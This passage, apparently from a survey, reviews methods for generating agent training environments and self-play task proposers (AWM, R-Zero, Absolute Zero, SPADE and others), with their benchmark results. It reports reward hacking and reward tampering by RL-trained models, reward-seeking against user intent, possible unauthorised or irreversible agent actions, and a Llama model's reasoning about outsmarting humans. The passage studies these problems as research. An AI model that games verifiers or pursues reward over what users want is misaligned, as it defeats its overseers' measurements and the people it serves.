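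The system can save a successful correction as a reusable procedure. It also turns scenes into navigation tasks, in which an agent must reach a place or find an object. The engine's map of walkable areas confirms that a route exists, and the agent's distance to the target determines success. This verifier is simple and reliable, but the map would not help check whether an agent had, for example, repaired a machine.

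SimWorld Studio gives the language model the agent's recent success rates, so that new scenes get harder when the agent stops improving and easier when it fails too often. The agent learns by collecting written rules from experience, and its network weights do not change. After practice in these adaptive environments, its success rate in tests was 18 percentage points higher than after practice in fixed environments and 40 points higher than without practice. In a separate experiment, practice in generated worlds also helped on navigation benchmarks from other sources.

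| System | What it changes | How it judges difficulty | Evidence on tasks it did not generate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environment evolution | The situations, skills and length of a command-line task | Rarity and number of steps, with the training order set by the agent's success rate | 71.5% and 64.9% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 |
| COvolve | The code of a maze, a navigation area or traffic | Success rate of the current mixture of policies | 100% in three easier grid worlds and 71% in a new town |
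| SimWorld Studio | The layout of a three-dimensional scene | The agent's recent success rates | Improvement on outside navigation benchmarks |

### Broken tasks

Wang and colleagues had two language models inspect 100 of AWM's environments. GPT-5.1 found bugs in 74% of them and classified 14.0% of the tasks as impossible to complete because of a bug. Claude Sonnet 4.5 found bugs in 83% but classified only 11.5% of the tasks as impossible. For EnvScaler, GPT-5.1 classified 57.1% of tasks as impossible and Claude Sonnet 4.5 classified 46.8%. People who examined AWM's bugs attributed 44% to unusual inputs that the code did not handle, such as missing values, and 14% to operations that broke the database's own rules.

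About 4% of training attempts ended in an environment error. The share of impossible tasks is higher because an application can run without errors and still lack a tool the task needs.

These bugs make it hard to measure how difficult the tasks are. Agents never solved between 24% and 28% of AWM's training tasks, which Wang and colleagues interpret as a sign of real difficulty. But if 12% to 14% of all tasks are broken and impossible to solve, they could make up about half of the unsolved ones.

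A broken task wastes computation if all 16 attempts at it earn 0. It does more harm if the judge awards 0.1 to some of them, because the agent may learn to repeat whatever looked like progress.

Fan and colleagues filtered much more strictly. From 47,678 terminal environments that others had published, they kept 127, or 0.3%. They found many environments with damaged files or with tests that did not match the instructions. But the filter also removed any environment that Claude Opus 5 solved in more than four of eight attempts or in fewer than 30 turns on average, so a rejected environment was not necessarily broken. They added newly generated environments that passed the same filters to reach a pool of 500.

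In SimWorld Studio, physical errors were rare for text-only requests but more common when the request included an image. According to the paper's text, the two best models avoided collisions at a rate of at least 0.98 in every setting, but its table lists 0.86 and 0.81 for requests with an image. Matching the request was harder, with the best model scoring 0.63 out of 1 for following a text description.

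### Verifiers that accept wrong answers

Each time Fan and colleagues rewrite an environment, a reference solution must pass its tests and an empty solution must fail them. The first requirement ensures that the task is possible, and the second that the agent can't succeed by doing nothing. Faulty tests can still meet both requirements. Suppose the task is to write a sorted list to a file, but the tests check only that the file exists. The reference solution creates the file and the empty solution doesn't, so both requirements are met, but an agent can earn the full reward by creating a file with any contents.

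Fan and colleagues therefore have a language model review each environment against a list of requirements. While developing the method, they had people inspect the accepted environments, and added a requirement for each problem the model had missed. They continued until these people found no more problems, but do not give an error rate for the final verifiers.

*Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* describes four games with deliberate flaws, including one where the agent could tamper with the reward and one where it evaluated its own work. Models trained by reinforcement learning often learned to exploit the flaws without being told to.

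To test how consistent AWM's judge is, Wang and colleagues had three language models each judge the same 100 attempts five times. GPT-5.1 gave the same verdict on task completion all five times for 90.8% of the attempts, Claude Sonnet 4.5 for 82.0% and an open Qwen model for 76.3%. These figures don't measure accuracy, since a judge can give the same wrong verdict every time. Measuring accuracy would require comparing the judge's verdicts with reliable ones, for example from people who had inspected the databases.

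The training results are indirect evidence that the combined verifier is better. At all three model sizes, training with it gave higher scores than training with either part alone on BFCLv3 and τ²-bench, and scores at least as high on MCP-Universe. Wang and colleagues also say that the program alone did better than the judge alone, but it did so in only three of the nine comparisons they report.

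### Idealised tools and familiar tests

AWM's applications are tidier than real ones. The user is always already logged in, so the agent gets no practice with access rights. Wang and colleagues did not test what happens when a record is corrupted or a tool returns text containing new instructions for the agent. They warn that an overeager agent could read data without permission or make irreversible changes.

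AWM also contains no tasks that the agent should refuse, and it penalises an agent that makes no tool call. This may be why the two smaller models became slightly worse at recognising when no available function was suitable. The 8B model's score on this part of BFCLv3 fell from 76.4% to 70.8%.

Outside benchmarks can also resemble the training tasks. AWM's applications include shops, travel services and financial services, and the benchmarks cover some of the same areas. Wang and colleagues did not design the environments for any benchmark, and the tools and requests differ, but the tests do not show how an agent would do in a field that AWM never covers. The conversations in τ²-bench differ more from the training tasks, since AWM's agents never practised talking to a customer.

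The usual objection to task generators applies less strongly to environments written as code. AWM needs no access to the parameters of an existing environment, and agents trained in its environments improved on tests from other sources. But every AWM environment is a database with tools, and SimWorld Studio can place only objects it has or can obtain. A generator can also write new rules much more easily than it can check whether they match those of a real bank or street.

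### More environments or more varied ones

When Wang and colleagues trained the 4B model in only 10 AWM environments, it did much worse on the benchmarks than before training. With 100 environments its results improved substantially, and with 526 they improved further. This resembles the overfitting in the CoinRun experiments.

The experiment changed the number and the variety of environments together. As the collection grew, it kept covering new topics, and the average difference between environments stayed about the same. A comparison of all 1,000 programs found no near-duplicate functions across environments. Separating the effects of number and variety would require comparing, for example, 500 different shops with 500 applications of many kinds.

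Some evidence suggests that the number of environments is not all that matters. With the same number of environments, AWM did better than EnvScaler on BFCLv3 and MCP-Universe. Variety could explain this, but the two systems also differ in how they train agents and in how many of their tasks work. *SimWorld Studio* reports more direct evidence that the diversity of its environments improved generalisation in navigation.

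### Variety and reward-seeking

Variety may also encourage an unwanted strategy called reward-seeking, in which an agent works out what the grader is likely to reward and does that. This could earn rewards in every environment, while a skill such as looking up an order before cancelling it may help in only one. The two often lead to the same actions, but a reward-seeking agent will also satisfy a faulty verifier when it knows that the user wanted something else.

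Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues from four organisations, introduces a mathematical framework for how training makes a trait more or less common. The framework predicts that, for the same amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, including reward-seeking.

Suppose a model starts with a local skill with a weight of 0.01 and a reward-seeking strategy with a weight of 0.0001, where a larger weight means more frequent use. Each weight doubles after every ten updates in an environment where that skill or strategy works. After 100 updates in a single environment where both work, both weights have doubled ten times, so the local skill is still 100 times as common.

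Now suppose the 100 updates are spread over ten environments, each of which needs a different local skill. Each local skill gets only ten updates, so its weight doubles once, to 0.02. Reward-seeking works in all ten environments, so its weight doubles ten times, to about 0.10, which is five times the weight of each local skill. The same reasoning applies to harmless general strategies, such as reading the instructions carefully.

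*Physics of RL* describes an earlier toy model that led to the same hypothesis. In this model, reward-seeking can become dominant even if it is very rare at first, as long as training is varied enough. The rarer it is at first, the more variety is needed, and the boundary is close to a straight line on a log-log plot.

Van der Weij and colleagues also tested their framework, trait selection decomposition, on real models and report that it held across several kinds of reinforcement learning. This supports using the framework to measure what makes a trait spread. The prediction about variety also depends on how often a model initially considers its reward, and on whether considering it earns more reward than an ordinary skill does. If every verifier accepted only what the user wanted, reward-seeking would have less of an advantage.

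Evidence conflicts on whether current training produces reward-seeking. Apollo Research and OpenAI took versions of a model from different stages of training and used artificial documents to teach each one that its grader rewarded one thing while its users or some other authority wanted another. They found that reinforcement learning can increase reward-seeking as training proceeds. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the experiment with the open model Olmo 3 and did not find the effect. Both experiments compared earlier and later stages of training, so neither tested whether more varied environments make reward-seeking more likely.

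## Language models that set their own tasks

In proposer-solver training, unlike in AWM, the model that writes the tasks also learns from the agent's results. One language model, the proposer, writes problems, and another, the solver, attempts each problem several times. Reinforcement learning trains the solver to answer correctly and the proposer to write problems that the solver gets right only some of the time. Often a single model plays both roles with different instructions. The idea goes back to asymmetric self-play, and the target difficulty resembles Goal GAN's band of success rates, but here a problem can be anything the model can write.

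The proposer therefore needs no access to environment parameters. However, something has to determine the right answer to each new problem. The proposer also tends to write the kinds of problem it was already likely to write, so its training distribution may be narrow even though nobody restricted it.

### Answers from running code

In *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025), the proposer writes a short program and an input, and Python runs the program to get the correct output. The solver must predict the output, find an input that produces a given output, or write a program that fits several input-output examples. The system rejects programs that crash, use certain risky packages or give different outputs when run twice.

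If the solver succeeds with probability p, the proposer receives a reward of 1 − p, or 0 if p is 0 or 1. A problem with a success rate of 0.1 gives a reward of 0.9, while a success rate of 0.5 gives 0.5. The learnability score would rank the second problem higher. The same model plays both roles, and its only starting example is a program that returns its input unchanged. The prompt for each new problem includes some of the model's earlier problems and an instruction to write something different.

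### Answers from a vote

Most questions do not come with a program that computes the answer. *R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) has a proposer write maths problems in ordinary language and treats the solver's most common answer as correct. The proposer and solver are separate copies of the same model and take turns training.

For each problem, the solver gives ten answers. If a share a of them match the most common answer, the proposer earns

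1 − 2|a − ½|,

minus a penalty for writing similar problems in the same batch. The reward is highest when half of the answers agree. After a few updates, the proposer writes 8,000 problems, and the program keeps those on which three to seven of the ten answers agree. The solver then trains on these problems with GRPO, earning 1 for each answer that matches the majority and 0 for any other.

Suppose the proposer asks how many whole numbers from 1 to 100 are divisible by 4 or 6. There are 25 multiples of 4 and 16 multiples of 6, and 8 numbers are multiples of both, so the answer is 25 + 16 − 8 = 33. A common mistake is to subtract only the 4 multiples of 24, which gives 37. If six of the solver's answers are 37, three are 33 and one is 41, the program records 37 as correct. The proposer earns 1 − 2 × 0.1 = 0.8 before the penalty, and the problem passes the filter.

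In training, the solver makes five new attempts. If three give the wrong answer, 37, and two give the right answer, 33, GRPO assigns a score of +0.82 to each wrong answer and −1.22 to each right one, so the update makes the mistake more likely. In Absolute Zero, the same question would be written as a program that counts the numbers, and Python would return 33. If three in ten answers were right, the proposer would earn 0.7, and training would favour the right answer.

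Huang and colleagues justify their target with a lower bound on how far the solver is from the best possible policy. The bound is proportional to the learnability score, p(1 − p). But p is the chance that an answer matches the majority answer, so the bound does not show how much the solver can learn about the true answer.

### How much the models gained

The table gives average scores before and after training. Absolute Zero's average covers coding and maths, while R-Zero's covers seven maths benchmarks, so their scores are not comparable. The last column shows the result of training only the solver.

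| System | Base model | Before | After | After, with an untrained proposer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute Zero | Qwen2.5-7B | 39.8 | 46.8 | 45.4 |
| Absolute Zero | Qwen2.5-7B-Coder | 40.2 | 50.4 | not reported |
| R-Zero | Qwen3-4B-Base | 42.6 | 49.9 | 45.0 |
| R-Zero | Qwen3-8B-Base | 48.6 | 53.7 | 52.1 |
| R-Zero | OctoThinker-3B | 26.6 | 29.3 | 27.5 |
| R-Zero | OctoThinker-8B | 36.4 | 38.5 | 37.0 |

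Absolute Zero's coder model beat the best earlier model of its size by 1.8 points, although that earlier model had trained on 57,000 maths problems selected by people. The coder model's maths average rose from 23.9 to 39.1 even though it had practised only on code. However, Qwen's instruction-tuned version of the 7B model scores 46.7, almost the same as the 7B model trained with Absolute Zero. The method may therefore bring out abilities that ordinary further training would also produce. Gains also depended on the base model. Llama 3.1-8B gained only 3.2 points from Absolute Zero, compared with 4.5 from a curated set of problems.

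Training the proposer contributed less than one might expect. With Qwen2.5-7B, the untrained proposer accounted for 5.6 of the 7.0 points gained. With Qwen3-8B-Base, it accounted for 3.5 of 5.1. The proposer mattered more for R-Zero's smaller Qwen model, where training it added 4.9 of the 7.4 points. (The text of the R-Zero paper gives a gain of about 6.5 points for this model, but the scores in its table average to the higher figure.)

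Zhao and colleagues also report that Llama occasionally produced worrying reasoning during this training, including an aim to outsmart "intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". They conclude that such systems still need human oversight, even if people no longer write the tasks.

R-Zero's 4B model improved for three rounds and then got worse, while the 0.6B model peaked after the first. Huang and colleagues used GPT-4o to check the majority answers on samples of 200 problems. The share of correct answers fell from 79% in the first round to 63% in the third because the problems got harder.

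Wrong answers do not fully explain the decline. In a separate check with a different judge, the 0.6B model started to get worse when 71% of its majority answers were right, while the 4B model was still improving when only 49% of its were. Huang and colleagues suspect that a model trained only on its own output also loses variety.

### When training collapses

In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) separated two parts of the system that could prevent such a decline. The reward determines what the solver learns from a problem, and the filter controls whether the problem enters training. They used a single model, Qwen3-4B-Base, to both set and solve the problems.

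They tested it on two tasks. In the coding task, the solver predicts the output of a Python program, as in Absolute Zero. The other task has the same form but uses a tiny language that Pu and colleagues designed, with 15 operators and two whole-number variables. Every valid expression has exactly one whole-number result, and the model cannot have seen the language before.

The filter admits a program only if it runs and gives the same output twice. Without the filter, any response in the right format enters training. Under the "true" reward, the solver's answer has to match the computed output. Under "agreement", the solver's reward is the share of 16 answers that match its own. The proposer gets a higher reward when the solver fails, and failure is judged against either the computed output ("true") or the output that the proposer claimed ("own claim").

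The table gives accuracy after training. The untrained model scored about 0.14 on the coding task and 0.53 on the small language.

| Proposer's reward | Solver's reward | Filter | Coding | Small language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | On | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| True | Agreement | On | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Own claim | Agreement | On | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| True | True | Off | 0.002 | 0.50 |
| Own claim | True | Off | 0.006 | 0.58 |
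| True | Agreement | Off | 0.002 | 0.38 |
| Own claim | Agreement | Off | 0.007 | 0.18 |

All four configurations learned the coding task when the filter was on, including the one in which neither reward used the computed output. Without the filter, their performance on that task fell to nearly zero, but on the small language only the two solvers rewarded for agreement collapsed. The claim that no reward can replace the filter therefore holds for Python but not for a language in which every problem has one clear answer.

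The collapse was possible because a solver rewarded for agreement can earn the full reward by always giving the same answer. If it answered 0 to every problem, all 16 answers would agree and the reward would be 1, even though almost every answer would be wrong. The difference between the agreement reward and true accuracy rose to nearly 1 within about 200 steps. Pu and colleagues call this collapse irreversible. Once all the answers agree, they all earn the same reward, so GRPO has no differences in reward to learn from. Pu and colleagues ran seven configurations but did not test whether switching the filter back on would help.

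Solvers rewarded for true answers failed because the proposer filled the training set with ambiguous programs. For example, a program that prints an unordered set may list the elements differently each time, so no fixed answer is reliably correct and the reward becomes uninformative. The small language is designed to exclude such programs.

On the coding task, when the solver was rewarded for agreement and the filter was off, the model collapsed in fewer steps if the proposer had access to the true outputs than if it relied on its own claims, though both versions ended near zero. Pu and colleagues explain that a proposer with the true outputs writes clean, well-structured programs, on which the solver settles into agreement fastest. They did not test this explanation separately, and it is hard to reconcile with their statement that agreement is easiest to reach on ambiguous programs. They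 demonstrate the faster collapse only on the coding task. On the small language, the model whose proposer had the true outputs finished higher, at 0.38 against 0.18.

They also let a fixed share of the rejected programs through. With 5% admitted, accuracy on the coding task fell only from 0.674 to 0.668, but the gap between agreement and true accuracy in training rose from 0.16 to 0.44. Coding accuracy was 0.651 with 20% admitted and 0.004 with 40%. At 40%, the average over several benchmarks was still slightly above its starting value, so the failure would not have been visible from that average alone.

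The small language's test had only 150 problems, so a rise from 0.53 to 0.60 could be chance, and the results are better evidence about collapse than about learning. But the coding results suggest that R-Zero declines because it admits problems according to the solver's own votes and so has no independent filter.

Even with a strict filter, the model stopped improving once it had worked through the stored problems. Late in training, less than 1% of the proposer's output qualified for the training set. Letting in more of the rejected programs did not help. Pu and colleagues suggest occasionally adding outside problems.

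### Problems that only look new

A proposer's problems can also become more repetitive while still appearing new. R-Zero's repetition penalty compares the wording of problems within a batch. *R-Diverse* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) found that this penalty kept falling during training even as the problems became more repetitive.

Some problems differed only in their wording or story. The proposer asked in three ways how many arrangements of the letters in "MATHEMATICS" keep the vowels apart. It also asked about painting a row of 10 houses in three colours and a row of 20 houses in ten, with no two neighbours the same colour. Both house problems take the same reasoning. Other problems came back in later rounds, and the penalty could not detect these repeats because it had no record of earlier batches.

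R-Diverse addresses the first problem by using a separate code model to translate each question into a short Python solution with neutral variable names. A second model turns the solution into a vector, and the program compares these vectors instead of the questions' wording. The two questions about houses should then count as similar.

To stop old problems from returning, R-Diverse also stores the vectors from all earlier rounds. The proposer pays a penalty of

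½ max(m − 0.5, 0) + ½ max(v − 0.25, 0),

where m is the new problem's similarity to the closest stored problem and v is its average similarity to all of them. If m is 0.9 and v is 0.35, the penalty is 0.2 + 0.05 = 0.25. That cancels half of the highest possible reward for difficulty, which is 0.5 in this version. Old problems also make up 30% of the solver's training set, so that it does not forget them.

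On Qwen3-4B-Base, R-Diverse raised the maths average in each of five rounds, from 42.6 to 52.6, while R-Zero peaked at 49.1 and then fell to 42.9. On the 8B model, R-Diverse reached 56.5, while R-Zero peaked at 54.7 and fell to 53.1. The 4B model reached only 49.6 without the penalty for resembling stored problems, and 50.5 when the program compared wording instead of solutions.

GPT-4o judged whether new problems repeated earlier ones. The share of repeats rose from 71% to 84% with R-Zero and fell from 59% to 53% with R-Diverse. GPT-4o had instructions to count doubtful cases as repeats, so the trends are more informative than the exact figures.

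Li and colleagues also report that the 4B model's average over maths and general reasoning rose by 9.6 points. That figure is probably too high, because they scored the untrained model at 37.4 on one general reasoning benchmark, while Huang and colleagues measured 50.6. With the higher starting score, the average gain would be 6.3 points.

R-Diverse still takes its answers from a vote but improves steadily, which supports the suspicion that wrong answers were not the only cause of R-Zero's decline. However, penalising repetition only pushes the proposer away from what it has already written, without giving it new knowledge.

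### Documents

*SPICE* (2025) has the proposer write problems based on documents from a large collection. The documents are meant to reduce invented facts and to overcome what the paper calls information symmetry, in which the proposer has no knowledge that the solver lacks because both roles use the same model and nothing else. A document about an unfamiliar chemical process, for instance, can supply facts the proposer would not have produced by itself.

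*SPICE* reports better results on maths and general reasoning benchmarks than self-play without documents. Documents can extend the problems to subjects beyond those the model tends to generate, but the higher scores do not show whether the reasoning in the problems is also more varied.

### Task specifications

Acikgoz, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Tool-R0*, give the proposer much less to start from. They train small models to call software tools. Each problem starts from a specification of the subject area, the type of conversation, the number of tools available and the number of calls needed. A program draws these values from a distribution that a person chose. The proposer then writes the user's request, the tools and the correct calls.

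Simple checks confirm that the tools exist and that the values in the calls appear in the request. The solver must also reproduce the proposer's answer in several attempts before a problem enters training. This gives some protection against bad answers, but the proposer and solver started as the same model and may make the same mistake.

Qwen2.5-1.5B's average score on five tool-use benchmarks rose from 24.9 to 47.8, although the five scores in the paper's table average 47.3. The same model averaged between 43.6 and 46.1 after training on each of four curated datasets, the largest of which had 210,000 examples. Stronger models gained less. Qwen2.5-3B rose from 44.0 to 48.5 and Llama-3.2-3B from 36.1 to 40.5.

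With a frozen proposer, the 1.5B model still reached 41.7, so most of its gain did not depend on training the proposer. It reached only 30.4 when one set of weights was used for both roles. In Absolute Zero, by contrast, a single model learned both roles.

The specifications can make the proposer cover subjects and combinations it would seldom choose, but the model still has to fill them in from its own knowledge. Acikgoz and colleagues found that their generated problems resembled the benchmarks more closely than the curated datasets did, even though they had not used any benchmark problems. They attribute this to self-play, but it may be partly due to the subject areas, which a person chose.

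### Executable environments

*SPADE* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) combines documents with environments written as code. One model plays both a designer and an agent. The designer reads a document and writes a Python program that responds to the agent's actions over several turns, such as a puzzle in which the agent must run tests to find a hidden fault. The designer also writes a hint that explains the main idea without giving away the answer.

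The agent plays each environment 16 times with the hint and 16 times without it. Regret is the difference between the two average returns:

regret = return with the hint − return without it.

If the agent averages 0.65 with the hint and 0.30 without it, the regret is 0.35. The agent with the hint takes the place of PAIRED's antagonist, so impossible environments again have a regret of about 0. Regret makes up 40% of the designer's reward. The other 60% depends on whether the agent's success rate is close to the 0.4 to 0.6 range.

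SPADE provides the most direct evidence that outside material widens the range of tasks. By one measure of diversity, 100 environments written with documents were equivalent to 68 completely different ones, compared with only 4 for 100 environments written without documents. At one stage, the designer without documents produced the same rotating maze 41 times in a row. An untrained designer with documents produced environments just as varied as the trained designer's, so the variety came from the documents rather than from training.

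Liu and colleagues tested the agents on eight benchmarks not used in training, covering competition maths, science, programming and logic puzzles. The table shows a comparison with RLVE, a set of 400 environments that people designed.

| Base model | Before training | After RLVE | After SPADE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 38.9 | 42.5 | 44.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 49.8 | 53.8 | 55.5 |
| Qwen3-30B | 50.2 | 53.0 | 58.3 |

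The 30B model improved most on the puzzle benchmarks, which are the closest to the games it had practised. It gained between 6 and 18 points on them, compared with 5.4 in science, 4.1 in programming and only about 1 in competition maths.

Removing the documents lowered the 30B model's average from 58.3 to 53.5, and removing the designer's record of earlier environments lowered it to 53.2. With documents but neither the record nor any training for the designer, the average fell to 40.5, well below the untrained model, so variety alone was not enough. Training on a fixed set of environments that GPT-5.5, a stronger model, had written from documents gave an average of 53.0. Liu and colleagues chose each version's best checkpoint by its score on the same eight benchmarks, so these figures are probably somewhat too high.

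In a separate experiment, the designer wrote simulated software tools. The 30B model's score rose from 62.0 to 75.9 on ACEBench-Agent, from 49.0 to 54.7 on a multi-turn version of BFCL and from 49.0 to 52.6 on τ²-bench. The designer saw no benchmark problems, but it was instructed to write the same kind of task as these benchmarks contain. The experiment therefore shows transfer to new problems more clearly than to new kinds of problem.

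People still shaped SPADE's range of tasks by choosing the documents and the six kinds of skill the games exercise. With only two kinds, the average was 53.7 instead of 58.3. Liu and colleagues add that the designer cannot write an environment more complex than its base model can express. A document can describe a chemical plant, but the model still has to turn that description into a working simulation.
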